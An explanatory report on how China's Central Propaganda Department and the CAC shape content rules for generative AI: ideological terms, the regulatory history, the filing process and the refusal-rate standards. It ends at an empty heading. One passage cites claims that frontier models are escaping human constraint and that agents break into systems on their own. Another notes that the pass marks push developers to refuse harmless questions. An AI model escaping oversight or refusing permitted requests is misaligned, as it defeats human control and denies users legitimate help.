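# The Chinese Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department and content rules for generative AI

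## What the Department is and how it directs media and internet regulators

The Central Propaganda Department (中央宣传部) is the Chinese Communist Party organ that runs ideology, news and culture. It answers to the Party's Central Committee. Its official English name is the Publicity Department because Party officials grew wary of the English word "propaganda" in the 1990s. The Chinese word, *xuanchuan*, also covers publicity and isn't pejorative. The Party founded the Department in 1924 on a Soviet model, dissolved it in the Cultural Revolution and restored it in 1977. Its staff tell newspapers, broadcasters, publishers and film studios what to stress and what to leave out. They also register journalists, commission opinion surveys and work out the wording of official doctrine.

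Generative AI chatbots write for the public at enormous scale, and no editor reads the text first. China's rules require generative AI services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values", a list of twelve values that the Department is responsible for promoting. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a separate body, drafts and enforces most of these rules, and the Department's name seldom appears on them. Tracing the Department's influence therefore requires looking at the officials it shares with the regulators and the language they have in common.

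### Party rank and state agencies

In China the Party has authority over the government, and since March 2018 the constitution has described Party leadership as the defining feature of the country's socialism. In each broad field of policy, a Party organ sets the policy and state agencies carry it out. The Party also chooses the heads of those agencies and can remove them. The head of the Department sits on the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party, but the directors of the broadcasting and internet regulators do not.

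The Department has *lingdao* (领导, leadership) over the media, including the power to give binding orders. Officials distinguish this from *zhidao* (指导, guidance), which a recipient can weigh against other demands.

A reorganization in March 2018 shortened the chain of command. The Party broke up the state agency that had handled the press, publishing, film and broadcasting. Broadcasting and online video went to a new National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), which is still a state agency but works under the Department's leadership. The Department itself took over press, publishing and film, which it runs under state names, an arrangement known in Chinese as "one institution with two names". For example, a publisher's license carries the name of the National Press and Publication Administration, but that body's officials work for the Department.

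| Body | Formal tie to the Department |
|---|---|
| National Press and Publication Administration, National Copyright Administration, China Film Administration | State names under which the Department itself acts |
| State Council Information Office | Another of its state names; the Department absorbed the office in 2014 |
| NRTA | Separate state agency, under the Department's leadership since 2018 |
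| CAC | Separate Party and state body; its director is also a deputy head of the Department |

The Department and the broadcasting regulator shared a senior official seven years before the reorganization gave the Department formal leadership over broadcasting. Cai Fuchao became a deputy head of the Department and head of the regulator in February 2011, according to China News Service (中国新闻网), in *中国官方连打三“虎”* (2026). The Party announced his expulsion on 26 November 2026. Investigators accused him of taking huge sums from people he had helped with, among other things, the approval and sale of films and television programs.

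### The link to the CAC

The CAC issues regulations and fines companies under its state name. Under its Party name, it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Unlike the NRTA, it does not formally answer to the Department, but every CAC director so far (Lu Wei, Xu Lin and now Zhuang Rongwen) has also been a deputy head of the Department.

Zhuang still holds both posts. The CAC's repost of his 1 December article for the Central Committee's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang Rongwen 庄荣文, 2026), lists "deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department" before his two CAC titles. A notice from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office (中央网信办, 2026) about a meeting of internet officials on 5 November uses the same order. An official from the Party discipline team stationed in the Department also attended the meeting, which suggests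 that the team's oversight extends to the CAC.

The double post places the internet regulator's director in the Department's leadership, but how much this proves is debatable, because no public record shows an order passing from one body to the other through him. The CAC answers to Xi's commission, and its director may sit in the Department as much to inform propaganda officials of problems on the internet as to carry their wishes back. The CAC also has some authority over a website the Department supervises, Party Building Net (党建网), whose own description cites the CAC's approval of it as a source that other sites may repost. Still, the pattern of appointments has held through three directors, which is unlikely to be chance.

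It is less certain who holds the other posts in late 2026. Published lists of the Department's deputy heads include Cao Shumin, director of the NRTA, but such lists are slow to be updated. Some still name Sun Yeli as director of the State Council Information Office, although Mo Gaoyi held that job until the State Council removed him at the start of November, as the People's Daily (人民日报) reported in *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026). The notice named no successor.

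Li Shulei has headed the Department since October 2022. His predecessor, Huang Kunming, had held the post since October 2017. In October 2019, at the World Internet Conference, a state event in the town of Wuzhen, Huang read out a letter in which Xi counted AI among the technologies giving the internet new momentum and called governing the internet well a shared international duty. Li criticized the "imperfect rules" and "unreasonable order" of global internet management at the same conference in November 2022, two weeks into the job.

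On 7 November 2026 Li gave the keynote at the AI-themed World Media Summit in Beijing. Xinhua (新华网), in *第七届世界媒体峰会在北京举办 李书磊出席开幕式并发表主旨演讲* (2026), did not report what he said. It gave the views of unnamed guests, who wanted media organizations to adopt AI faster and help improve its governance. The report is good evidence that the head of propaganda treats AI as part of his field, but it gives little indication of what he thinks should happen to it.

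### Four terms and what they ask of a chatbot

The vocabulary of China's AI regulation comes largely from media work, and readers who take it at face value will misread the rules.

*Core socialist values* (社会主义核心价值观) are twelve values the Party adopted in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship for the individual. The Party reserves the right to define these values, including those that sound liberal. By "democracy", for example, it means democracy under its own leadership. A chatbot that wrote a speech calling for an end to one-party rule would breach the requirement, even if the speech appealed to freedom.

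*Positive energy* (正能量) is uplifting content that supports the Party's line. Providing it takes more than avoiding what the rules forbid. If a user asks about youth unemployment, a chatbot may break no rule by giving accurate figures, but it provides positive energy if it also describes training schemes and graduates who found work. In his *Qiushi* article, Zhuang says platforms should do more to spread such content and mentions a positive energy "action plan".

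*Public opinion guidance* (舆论导向) means steering what people think about events toward the Party's position, especially while news is breaking. Party leaders gave it its current importance after the 1989 protests, for which they partly blamed the press. After a factory explosion, for example, a chatbot following this principle would repeat the official death toll and describe the rescue, but would not speculate about who had hidden the safety reports.

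Under the principle of *main responsibility* (主体责任), the company that runs a service is accountable for its content. If a user tricks a chatbot into telling a forbidden joke about a leader, the operator is still accountable. Zhuang, who runs the regulator, describes platforms as the first gate in governing the internet and complains that some still care more about traffic than about responsibility. Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, applies the term directly to AI companies in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (张洪石, 2026), an opinion published in the People's Daily, a Party newspaper. Zhang argues that their main responsibility includes building safety assessment into development and operation.

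None of the four terms is precisely defined. Observers of the Chinese press have long held that the Department deliberately keeps the limits of acceptable reporting vague, because journalists who don't know exactly where the limits are avoid anything that might cross them. AI companies should have the same incentive, since they can lose their permission to operate over a bad answer and gain little from a daring one. This is an inference from how newsrooms behave, and only tests of the models can confirm it.

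### What the Party says about AI

Party writing on AI varies in authority, and readers can easily mistake a lecturer's essay for a government order. Xi's own statements rank highest. In October 2023, a national conference on propaganda work introduced "Xi Jinping Thought on Culture", the doctrine that now frames everything the Department does. Xi's instructions to the conference asked officials, among other tasks, to strengthen Party leadership over culture, foster core socialist values and make news media better at guiding opinion. The conference was not about AI, but officials have since brought the doctrine and AI together. At an August 2026 meeting on social science funding, which Li addressed, participants heard calls to study the doctrine and to apply digital and intelligent tools to research, according to Xinhua (新华网) in *2026年国家社科基金年度项目评审工作会议在京召开 李书磊出席并讲话* (2026).

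In January 2019, before today's AI chatbots existed, Xi told the Politburo that the media should explore using AI at every stage of news work, from gathering news to collecting readers' reactions. He also said the media should use mainstream values to steer algorithms, and the Party has wanted both to use AI and to control it ever since.

Zhuang's *Qiushi* article is the best recent guide to how the regulator thinks. It has no legal force, but Zhuang directs the agency that writes the rules. He quotes Xi's warning to the Politburo in November 2025 that if the Party cannot get past the internet, it cannot get past the test of staying in power. He then describes how regulators' work has grown. They once dealt mainly with information, and now also deal with data, algorithms, large models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). They have also gone from managing content to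 managing content, conduct and the actors behind it together. Zhuang also treats large models and agents as new channels for the Party's message, and asks for better results from them.

His list of AI's dangers is less political than one might expect, and much of it would fit in a European or American policy paper. It includes deepfakes, false information, "data poisoning" (corrupting what a model learns from), biased algorithms and criminals' use of agents. *把握数智发展时代潮流 促进网络空间命运与共* (Zhuang, 2026), written for the journal *Zhongguo Wangxin*, adds opaque algorithms, "intelligent manipulation" and agents that break into systems on their own. In *Qiushi* he does call for stronger "value guidance" of technology, but the heavier ideological language comes in his passages on propaganda.

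Other articles in *Qiushi* deal more directly with ideology. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, describes the manipulation of people's thinking through deepfakes and biased algorithms as a present threat, citing forged recordings of politicians that spread across borders in 2026. Qing Yuan attributes disputes over how to control deepfakes partly to differences between American and European governments, which start from individual rights, and developing countries, which balance those rights with the public interest. The essay also raises concerns beyond ideology, including signs that frontier models are escaping human constraint.

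The wording is different for foreign audiences. After Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, a commentator for Qiushi's website (求是网) wrote in *推动人工智能以人为本、向上向善* (2026) that the "common values of all humanity" should shape the values of AI. The Party uses this phrase to mean peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. The rules inside China require core socialist values instead.

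The bluntest warnings come from scholars, whose views are not binding. Yang Xiaotong of Zhejiang University, in *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对* (杨), argues that a chatbot's interface, training data and model design can each carry the ideology of the culture that produced them, and can weaken people's attachment to mainstream values. Wang and Yuan (王 and 袁, 2025), in *人工智能时代主流意识形态传播中的风险及其化解路径*, call for an "intelligent defense line" founded on Party leadership and guided by core socialist values. *文生视频模型的意识形态风险及其防范化解之策* adds that models that turn text into video pose risks to political direction and public opinion guidance. These arguments infer what the technology might do to people's beliefs from how it works. They are plausible, but they do not rest on measured effects.

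Jiang Guangxue and Zheng Fangyuan both hold Party posts at Peking University. In *基于 AI“情绪价值”功能风险审视的高校网络思政治理* (蒋 and 郑, 2026), they observe that students confide in chatbots and take advice about life from them. They see this as a problem for the university's political education because the models learned from large amounts of unverified internet text. They propose data rules and specialized models under the university's control.

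Some Party publications give more space to other questions. In *Red Flag Manuscripts*, an editor's note to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (红旗文稿, 2026) mentions AI's risks to values, but the first essay after it, by Yang Jianlei, is mostly about chips, electricity and industry. Yang insists that AI is a tool with no value judgment or moral responsibility of its own. If so, responsibility for a chatbot's values falls on people, which fits the doctrine of main responsibility. An article by the law scholar Zou Xuegeng for the Party's *Guangming Daily*, translated in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, begins with fraud by face-swapping and cloned voices.

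The Department's daily instructions do not appear in any of these journals. Bill Schiller of the *Toronto Star* has described weekly meetings at which officials tell chief editors which stories to push, play down or drop, with further orders in secret bulletins. Outsiders learn of these orders through leaks. One leaked order told websites to use bright red for the 60th anniversary of the People's Republic, and another capped negative reports at 30 percent. Leakers risk prison. A court jailed the journalist Shi Tao after he passed such instructions to a pro-democracy website. It is not publicly known whether AI companies receive such bulletins. Regulations are easier to study because they are dated and signed by named agencies.

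## How content rules spread from news apps to generative AI

The rules that Chinese chatbots follow began as a response to a news app. ByteDance launched Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. An algorithm chose stories to match each reader's interests, so the app had no front page like a newspaper's. "No one sees the same page," its founder, Zhang Yiming, said in a 2014 interview that the South China Morning Post later quoted.

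In December 2016 Zhang told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was not a media company, should not teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily replied that month, without naming the app, that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recounts in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). From 18 to 20 September 2017 the newspaper's website published a daily article attacking recommendation algorithms. The first blamed them for spreading vulgar content, the second for trapping readers in an "information cocoon" and the third for copyright abuses that hurt creators. The third also called on the government to improve its regulations.

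Some of these complaints were fair. An employee of another app told Sheehan that whenever user numbers dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds. But Sheehan thinks the Party's main worry was losing control of which stories people saw. At newspapers and websites, an editor had always chosen the lead story and could be punished for it, whereas Toutiao left the choice to software.

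The authorities punished news apps before they regulated them. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its feed of social news with a "New Era" channel that carried the Party's version of events. In April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The NRTA, which had come under the Department's leadership the month before, permanently banned Neihan Duanzi, ByteDance's app for jokes and memes. In a published apology, Zhang admitted that the app's content had clashed with core socialist values and promised to increase his review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. No public document shows that the Department ordered the ban. The timing suggests that it may have, but the CAC was also punishing ByteDance that month.

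### From sorting content to steering algorithms

The CAC issued its first regulations on these technologies in late 2019. In November, soon after a face-swapping app called Zao alarmed the public, it issued rules on online audio and video. The rules banned using deep learning to make fake news and required labels on fabricated recordings.

The Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, in force since March 2020, went much further and gave every platform an editor's duties. They divide all online content into three kinds, to be encouraged, discouraged or banned. In their recommendation systems, platforms must actively present the first kind, resist the second and never show the third. Staff must also manually adjust lists of trending topics to make them look politically desirable.

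The Central Propaganda Department was itself one of the nine bodies that issued the next document, the September 2021 Guiding Opinions on algorithms. *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, lists the Department second, after the CAC. The notice also went to provincial propaganda departments. "Opinions" of this kind set goals for officials and carry no fines. These gave agencies about three years to build a system for governing algorithms, including filing and security assessments.

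The Opinions are heavily ideological. They say algorithms must promote core socialist values and follow the correct political direction, and companies should use them to spread positive energy more accurately and effectively. Officials are to study the ideological risks that algorithms create, while companies bear main responsibility for the results. The Opinions also direct the internet regulator to set up a lasting mechanism for working with propaganda departments and other bodies, so the Department has had a documented role in governing algorithms since 2021.

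Binding rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. Article 6 of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread positive energy. Article 11 applies this requirement to front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows. Article 14 bans companies from manipulating the same trending lists to influence public opinion. Articles 11 and 14 are compatible only if promoting the Party's values does not count as manipulation.

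The Provisions also gave users rights, including the right to switch recommendations off. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the Provisions, but the first type of algorithm they cover is "generative or synthetic". Services that can sway public opinion had to file their algorithms with the CAC, and later AI rules reused this requirement.

On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC finished the rules on "deep synthesis", meaning the use of AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video. The rules took effect in January 2023. They applied the press doctrine of public opinion guidance to AI-generated content, required companies to review users' inputs as well as the outputs, and extended duties to firms that supply the technology for other providers' services.

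### ChatGPT and the Interim Measures

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but people reached it through virtual private networks and through small programs inside the messaging app WeChat. In February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent, which owns WeChat, and the payments company Ant Group to stop providing access. It also reported that companies would have to report to regulators before launching their own chatbots. The regulators published no such order, so the account depends on Nikkei's unnamed sources.

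State media were making a political case against ChatGPT at the same time. China Daily, the Department's English-language newspaper, warned that the chatbot could help the American government spread disinformation. In a video, one of its reporters asked ChatGPT about Xinjiang and objected that the answers matched Washington's position. A model trained largely on English-language text may well repeat views common in that text, but this is not evidence that a government directed it. China Daily was nonetheless treating foreign AI as an ideological threat two months before the CAC published draft rules.

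The draft rules for generative AI, released on 11 April 2023, would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, and that their models' output was "true and accurate". Sheehan (2023) pointed out in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that no developer could promise this, because language models can generate false statements. Chinese companies and scholars debated the draft publicly, and Sheehan later called the final version, issued in July, "significantly less restrictive".

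That is right about accuracy but not about politics. The final Article 4 asks companies only for effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. Its political clause hardly softened:

| Subject | April 2023 draft, Article 4 | Final Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | Generated content must "embody" them | Anyone providing or using a service must "uphold" them |
| Forbidden political content | Subversion, overthrow of the socialist system, separatism | The same, plus harm to national security, the national image and social stability |
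| Economic and social order | No content that might disrupt it | Dropped as a separate ban |
| Accuracy | Content must be true and accurate | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |

The revised rules dropped a technical requirement that the companies could not meet. The revision also removed the ban on content that might disrupt economic or social order, but the new wording on social stability covers some of the same content, and "national image" is at least as vague as the deleted wording.

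The larger concession is in Article 2, which limits the Interim Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under the official text of the Interim Measures (2023), companies, universities, research institutes and cultural bodies are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A bank whose staff use a model to summarize contracts does not have to comply, nor does a laboratory testing an unreleased model. A Chinese chatbot available only to users abroad also appears to fall outside the rules. The rules do cover foreign services that reach users in mainland China, and Article 20 directs the CAC to arrange for technical measures against those that break them.

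Article 2 also makes an exception where the state has separate rules on using generative AI for news, publishing, film, television or the arts. Those rules apply instead, which leaves room for the Department and the NRTA to set their own terms for AI in the industries they already control.

### Labels and companions

The 2025 labeling Measures, in force since September of that year, cover the origin of content. AI-generated material must carry a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider, and a visible or audible label where the material might mislead people. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. If there is no label but other signs point to AI, they must mark the material as suspected AI content. The rules are not specific to politics, but making files traceable also makes it easier to enforce main responsibility.

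In April 2026 the government issued Measures on AI companions, services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and the elderly. The CAC's draft of December 2025, as reposted by Huanqiu, covered emotional interaction in general, whereas the final version covers only continuing interaction. In the draft, the CAC also asked for training data that accords with core socialist values and reflects traditional Chinese culture. It was trying to apply the Party's values to a model's training data as well as its output.

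### Who signed

| Document | Issued | Bodies that signed with the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video Provisions | November 2019 | Ministry of Culture and Tourism, NRTA |
| Content ecosystem Provisions | December 2019 | None |
| Guiding Opinions on algorithms | September 2021 | Central Propaganda Department, NRTA, State Administration for Market Regulation; ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, Public Security, and Culture and Tourism |
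| Recommendation Provisions | December 2021 | Ministries of Industry and Information Technology and of Public Security; State Administration for Market Regulation |
| Deep synthesis Provisions | November 2022 | Ministries of Industry and Information Technology and of Public Security |
| Interim Measures | July 2023 | National Development and Reform Commission, NRTA; ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security |
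| Labeling Measures | March 2025 | Ministries of Industry and Information Technology and of Public Security; NRTA |
| Measures on human-like AI | April 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission, State Administration for Market Regulation; ministries of Industry and Information Technology and of Public Security |

The Department signed the 2021 Opinions but none of the five binding sets of rules that followed. The NRTA signed two of those five, the Interim Measures and the labeling Measures. It did not sign the 2026 Measures, whose five issuers are listed at the top of the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026).

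Article 16 of the Interim Measures lists eight authorities that are to manage generative AI, each within its own field. All but the press and publication authority, which is one of the Department's state names, signed the Measures. The Department therefore has a formal role in China's main regulation on generative AI, although the text never mentions it by name. The article does not specify that role, but it would most obviously include supervising AI-written books and journals. The CAC is responsible for chatbot filings.

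The Department has probably also signed a related rule under its state names. In December 2025 the CAC and seven other bodies issued the *Measures for the Classification of Online Information*, which classify online content that could harm minors. According to Mok (2026), the measures also apply to AI and algorithms. A 2023 State Council regulation had required the CAC to draw up this classification with seven authorities, including those for press and publication and for film, which are state names of the Department. The Department's signature is inferred from this regulation and the matching number of bodies.

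### The AI Law

All these documents rank below a statute, and China still has no general law on AI. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare one. By August, legal experts were discussing a draft proposed by scholars, in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Other academic drafts have followed, including one from Zhejiang University in October 2026.

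Officials' promises have grown firmer during 2026. In March the head of the legislature spoke only of more research (MLex, *China's top legislature flags AI law research*, 2026). By May the State Council planned to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation (MLex, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, 2026). A spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, repeated the promise on 31 July. On 3 November another commission official, Wang Ruomeng, said that the law would draw on China's experience of governing AI so far (Caixin 财新, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Three days later lawmakers ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica (People's Daily Online, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

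The government has not published a draft of the AI Law, so outsiders cannot say whether it will require core socialist values. The best-known proposals in the scholars' drafts are about other things, such as permits for high-risk AI, a national AI office and the use of copyrighted work in training. These drafts have no legal force, and Article 4 of the Interim Measures remains the main text on what a chatbot may write. The State Council also plans to revise the rules on internet information services, a less prominent agenda item that could matter sooner. Those rules contain the basic list of banned online content, and the recommendation Provisions cite them as part of their legal basis. A change to that list would apply to AI services even without an AI Law.

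### Did the top leaders dictate the rules?

Sheehan argues that worry about online content prompted China's AI regulations, which mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and companies then reshaped. Xi Jinping sets priorities and can overrule anyone, but state media have not described him as directing these regulations, although they often describe him that way in other fields.

Sheehan's best evidence concerns delivery workers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two food delivery companies pushed riders to run red lights, and how some died. The article, which drew on years of work by Chinese sociologists, caused a public outcry. Eleven months later the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included protection for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, a subject that has little to do with propaganda. Advisers who helped with the draft told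 Sheehan that the article was the reason for this protection.

Companies also influenced the rules. Officials had spoken of "deepfakes" until Tencent's research institute proposed the milder term "deep synthesis" in a May 2020 report, and the CAC adopted it. This may have backfired, because Tencent's report dealt with many harmless uses of the technology and the regulation ended up covering those too. Other agencies added their own concerns when they joined as signatories. For example, the recommendation rules included a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct only after the market regulator had joined.

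The 2026 Measures on human-like AI followed the same pattern: the CAC alone issued the draft, and the final text was narrower and had four more signatories. Sheehan infers that the CAC bureau collecting comments on a draft also wrote it. By that test, a legal bureau wrote the recommendation and deep synthesis rules, and a cybersecurity bureau wrote the generative AI draft. Comments on the human-like AI draft went to a bureau for network management technology.

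In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee, in a plan for legislation up to 2025, called for rules on both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan reads this as a success for the CAC, which had worked to get its concerns onto the leaders' agenda. He may be right, but most of the process is secret, and the plan could equally have been an instruction from the leadership.

The other difficulty is that Sheehan's account explains less about why the ideological demands survived every consultation than about why the rules contain so much besides ideology. The outsiders won protection for workers, a new name for deepfakes and a realistic standard of accuracy, but the rules still demanded positive energy, mainstream values or core socialist values.

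The Department might be part of the answer, but the texts do not prove it. Sheehan leaves the 2021 Guiding Opinions, the one document the Department signed by name, out of his detailed history because they contain only general principles. They came out between the August draft of the recommendation rules and the final version in December, but the changes between the two versions do not reveal the Department's influence. The CAC's August draft already used the Department's vocabulary, requiring mainstream values and positive energy, before the Department had signed anything on algorithms. The main changes that DigiChina lists concern fake news, discrimination, the elderly, monopolies and the number of agencies in charge.

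## How a model is tested, registered and policed for content

Before launching a chatbot to the public, a company in China must assess the chatbot's security, send the results to the internet regulator and let officials question the model themselves.

### The rule behind the assessment

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires an assessment of any generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". The phrase comes from a CAC regulation of November 2018, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). That regulation covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, live streaming and any other service that gives people a channel for their opinions or could incite them to particular activities.

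A chatbot that answers one person in private fits this list poorly. Regulators have nonetheless applied the phrase to nearly all public chatbots and image generators, Bit Wise reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Industry insiders said regulators sometimes also applied it to products meant only for businesses.

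Under the 2018 regulation, a company had to assess a service before launching it or before adding technology that greatly changed its influence on the public. It also had to do so after a surge in users, the spread of unlawful content or a written demand from regulators or the police. The company could carry out the assessment itself, but had to report to both the internet regulator and the police. The report included checks on users' identities, records of what they posted and arrangements for helping investigators. This procedure was designed for services whose users wrote the content, so the CAC created a second one for generative AI, in which officials test what the model writes.

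### Filing the chatbot

The start-up would normally file twice. The first filing registers its algorithm under the 2022 recommendation rules, and lawyers told Bit Wise that it was largely a formality. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, used the registry's user manual to show that companies had to name their training datasets and upload a security self-assessment. Companies did not have to hand over the algorithm or its code.

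The second filing, for large models, is much harder. The Guangzhou city government's guide *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes the steps. The company gets a form from the provincial internet regulator and returns it with a security assessment report, its user agreement, its privacy policy, its rules for annotators (the people who label training data), a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the model again and issues a filing number. If the model fails at the provincial stage, the company changes it and reapplies.

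The company must also supply two kinds of test account, one with its content filters on and one with them off. Testers can therefore see what the model writes before any filter removes it. The national standard for these tests defines "model-generated content" as the model's original, unprocessed output. A developer that ignored politics in training and relied on a filter to catch forbidden answers would risk failing. This gives companies a strong reason to train the limits into the model. The limits may then remain even when someone downloads the model and runs it outside China.

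Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced some of this testing to agencies they could not identify. In Shanghai, the local regulator's procurement document, *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, requires a contractor to provide at least 28 security assessments of online services, including generative AI, and to monitor services already in use. The contractor must also help the regulator answer companies' calls about filing and guide them through the paperwork. A contractor that both assesses services and helps applicants may not be entirely independent, but it probably knows what the regulator wants.

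Scholars have disagreed about whether filing amounts to a license. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan argued that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan, since a model gets its filing number only after two rounds of review. But a company can keep trying, and the CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the system knows how many models have stalled.

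The process typically took two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. The same article notes a weakness in the registry, which rarely shows new versions because a single entry can cover a whole family of models. Under the standard, companies are supposed to reassess their models after important updates, but they do this in-house.

The number of registered services has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 by August 2024, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) gives a total of 611 by November 2025. The CAC's latest count, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 by 31 October 2026. The 133 services added in September and October include three that run on phones and one AI companion.

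Another 955 apps and features use a model that has already been filed, so they completed a lighter procedure called registration. If the start-up had built its chatbot on such a model, it would have registered with the local regulator and, under the Guangzhou guide, would not have needed a security assessment report.

### What the standards measure

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, sets the passing marks. In February 2024 it published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document for companies preparing to file. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025. The 2025 standard is formally only recommended, but it supports the filing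 process, so a company that ignores it is unlikely to get a filing number.

Both titles contain the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". TC260's English title for the standard says "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, mostly chose "safety". English speakers may therefore expect a standard about AI escaping human control, but much of it is about what a chatbot is allowed to say. In its introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, its translation of an earlier draft, CSET judged that the text was mainly about content the Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

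The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of core socialist values, has eight. Three repeat the political bans in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Another three are terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, and violent, obscene or pornographic content, all of which many governments restrict at least in part. The last two, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, are broad enough to include political speech. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

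The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting text from a website, the company must examine a sample, and if more than 5 percent contains "illegal and unhealthy information" it must not use that source. It must check again after collection and then filter everything it has kept. The 2024 document took its definition of illegal and unhealthy information from the 2020 content ecosystem Provisions, so it applied a definition written for online platforms to training data. Companies may use foreign data but must combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, though the standard doesn't specify a ratio.

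The 2024 document also contained two instructions that were more openly political. It banned training on information the authorities had blocked, and it directed companies to screen users' messages to guide the model toward "positive" content. Neither instruction appears among the requirements of the 2025 standard. The change may matter little in practice, because the list of risks and the filtering remained.

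The company needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords for its filters, which it should update every week. The standard sets a minimum of 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under core socialist values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the company decides most of the list. It also needs at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's answers, plus two banks of at least 500 each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It updates the questions monthly.

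| Check | Minimum sample | Passing mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand and again with software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

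If the start-up draws 300 questions that its chatbot should refuse, the chatbot must refuse at least 285. If it draws 300 that the chatbot should answer, the chatbot may refuse at most 15. A model that refuses exactly 95 percent of forbidden questions in the long run has only a slightly better than even chance of passing on a random draw of 300. A model that refuses 97 percent has about a 98 percent chance. A cautious developer would therefore aim well above 95 percent, which could make the model refuse some harmless questions too.

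The limit on refusals is meant to prevent this. The bank of questions the chatbot should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as geography and health, so a company can't pass by blocking every question that mentions the government. But the company probably writes the questions itself, as CEIAS points out, and can choose easy ones. A chatbot that explains how the National People's Congress works might pass while refusing to say whether its elections are competitive. Only independent tests can show how often models refuse such questions.

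AI companies also helped write the standard. Its drafters include Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with universities, the national computer emergency response center and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Neither the Central Propaganda Department nor any state news organization is among them.

People's Daily Online, the listed company behind the Party newspaper's website, sells content review to AI developers. It was already reviewing material for other internet companies before chatbots became popular. A start-up's engineers may have little idea which phrases have recently become sensitive, and an ordinary software firm could easily miss a leader's wrong title or a phrase that departs from the Party line. The company's reviewers can spot these errors because they know the Party press's official wording. Selling these reviews gives the Party's press a way to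 influence AI products without an order from the Department, although the sales alone do not show how much any model's answers changed.

### Content and other dangers

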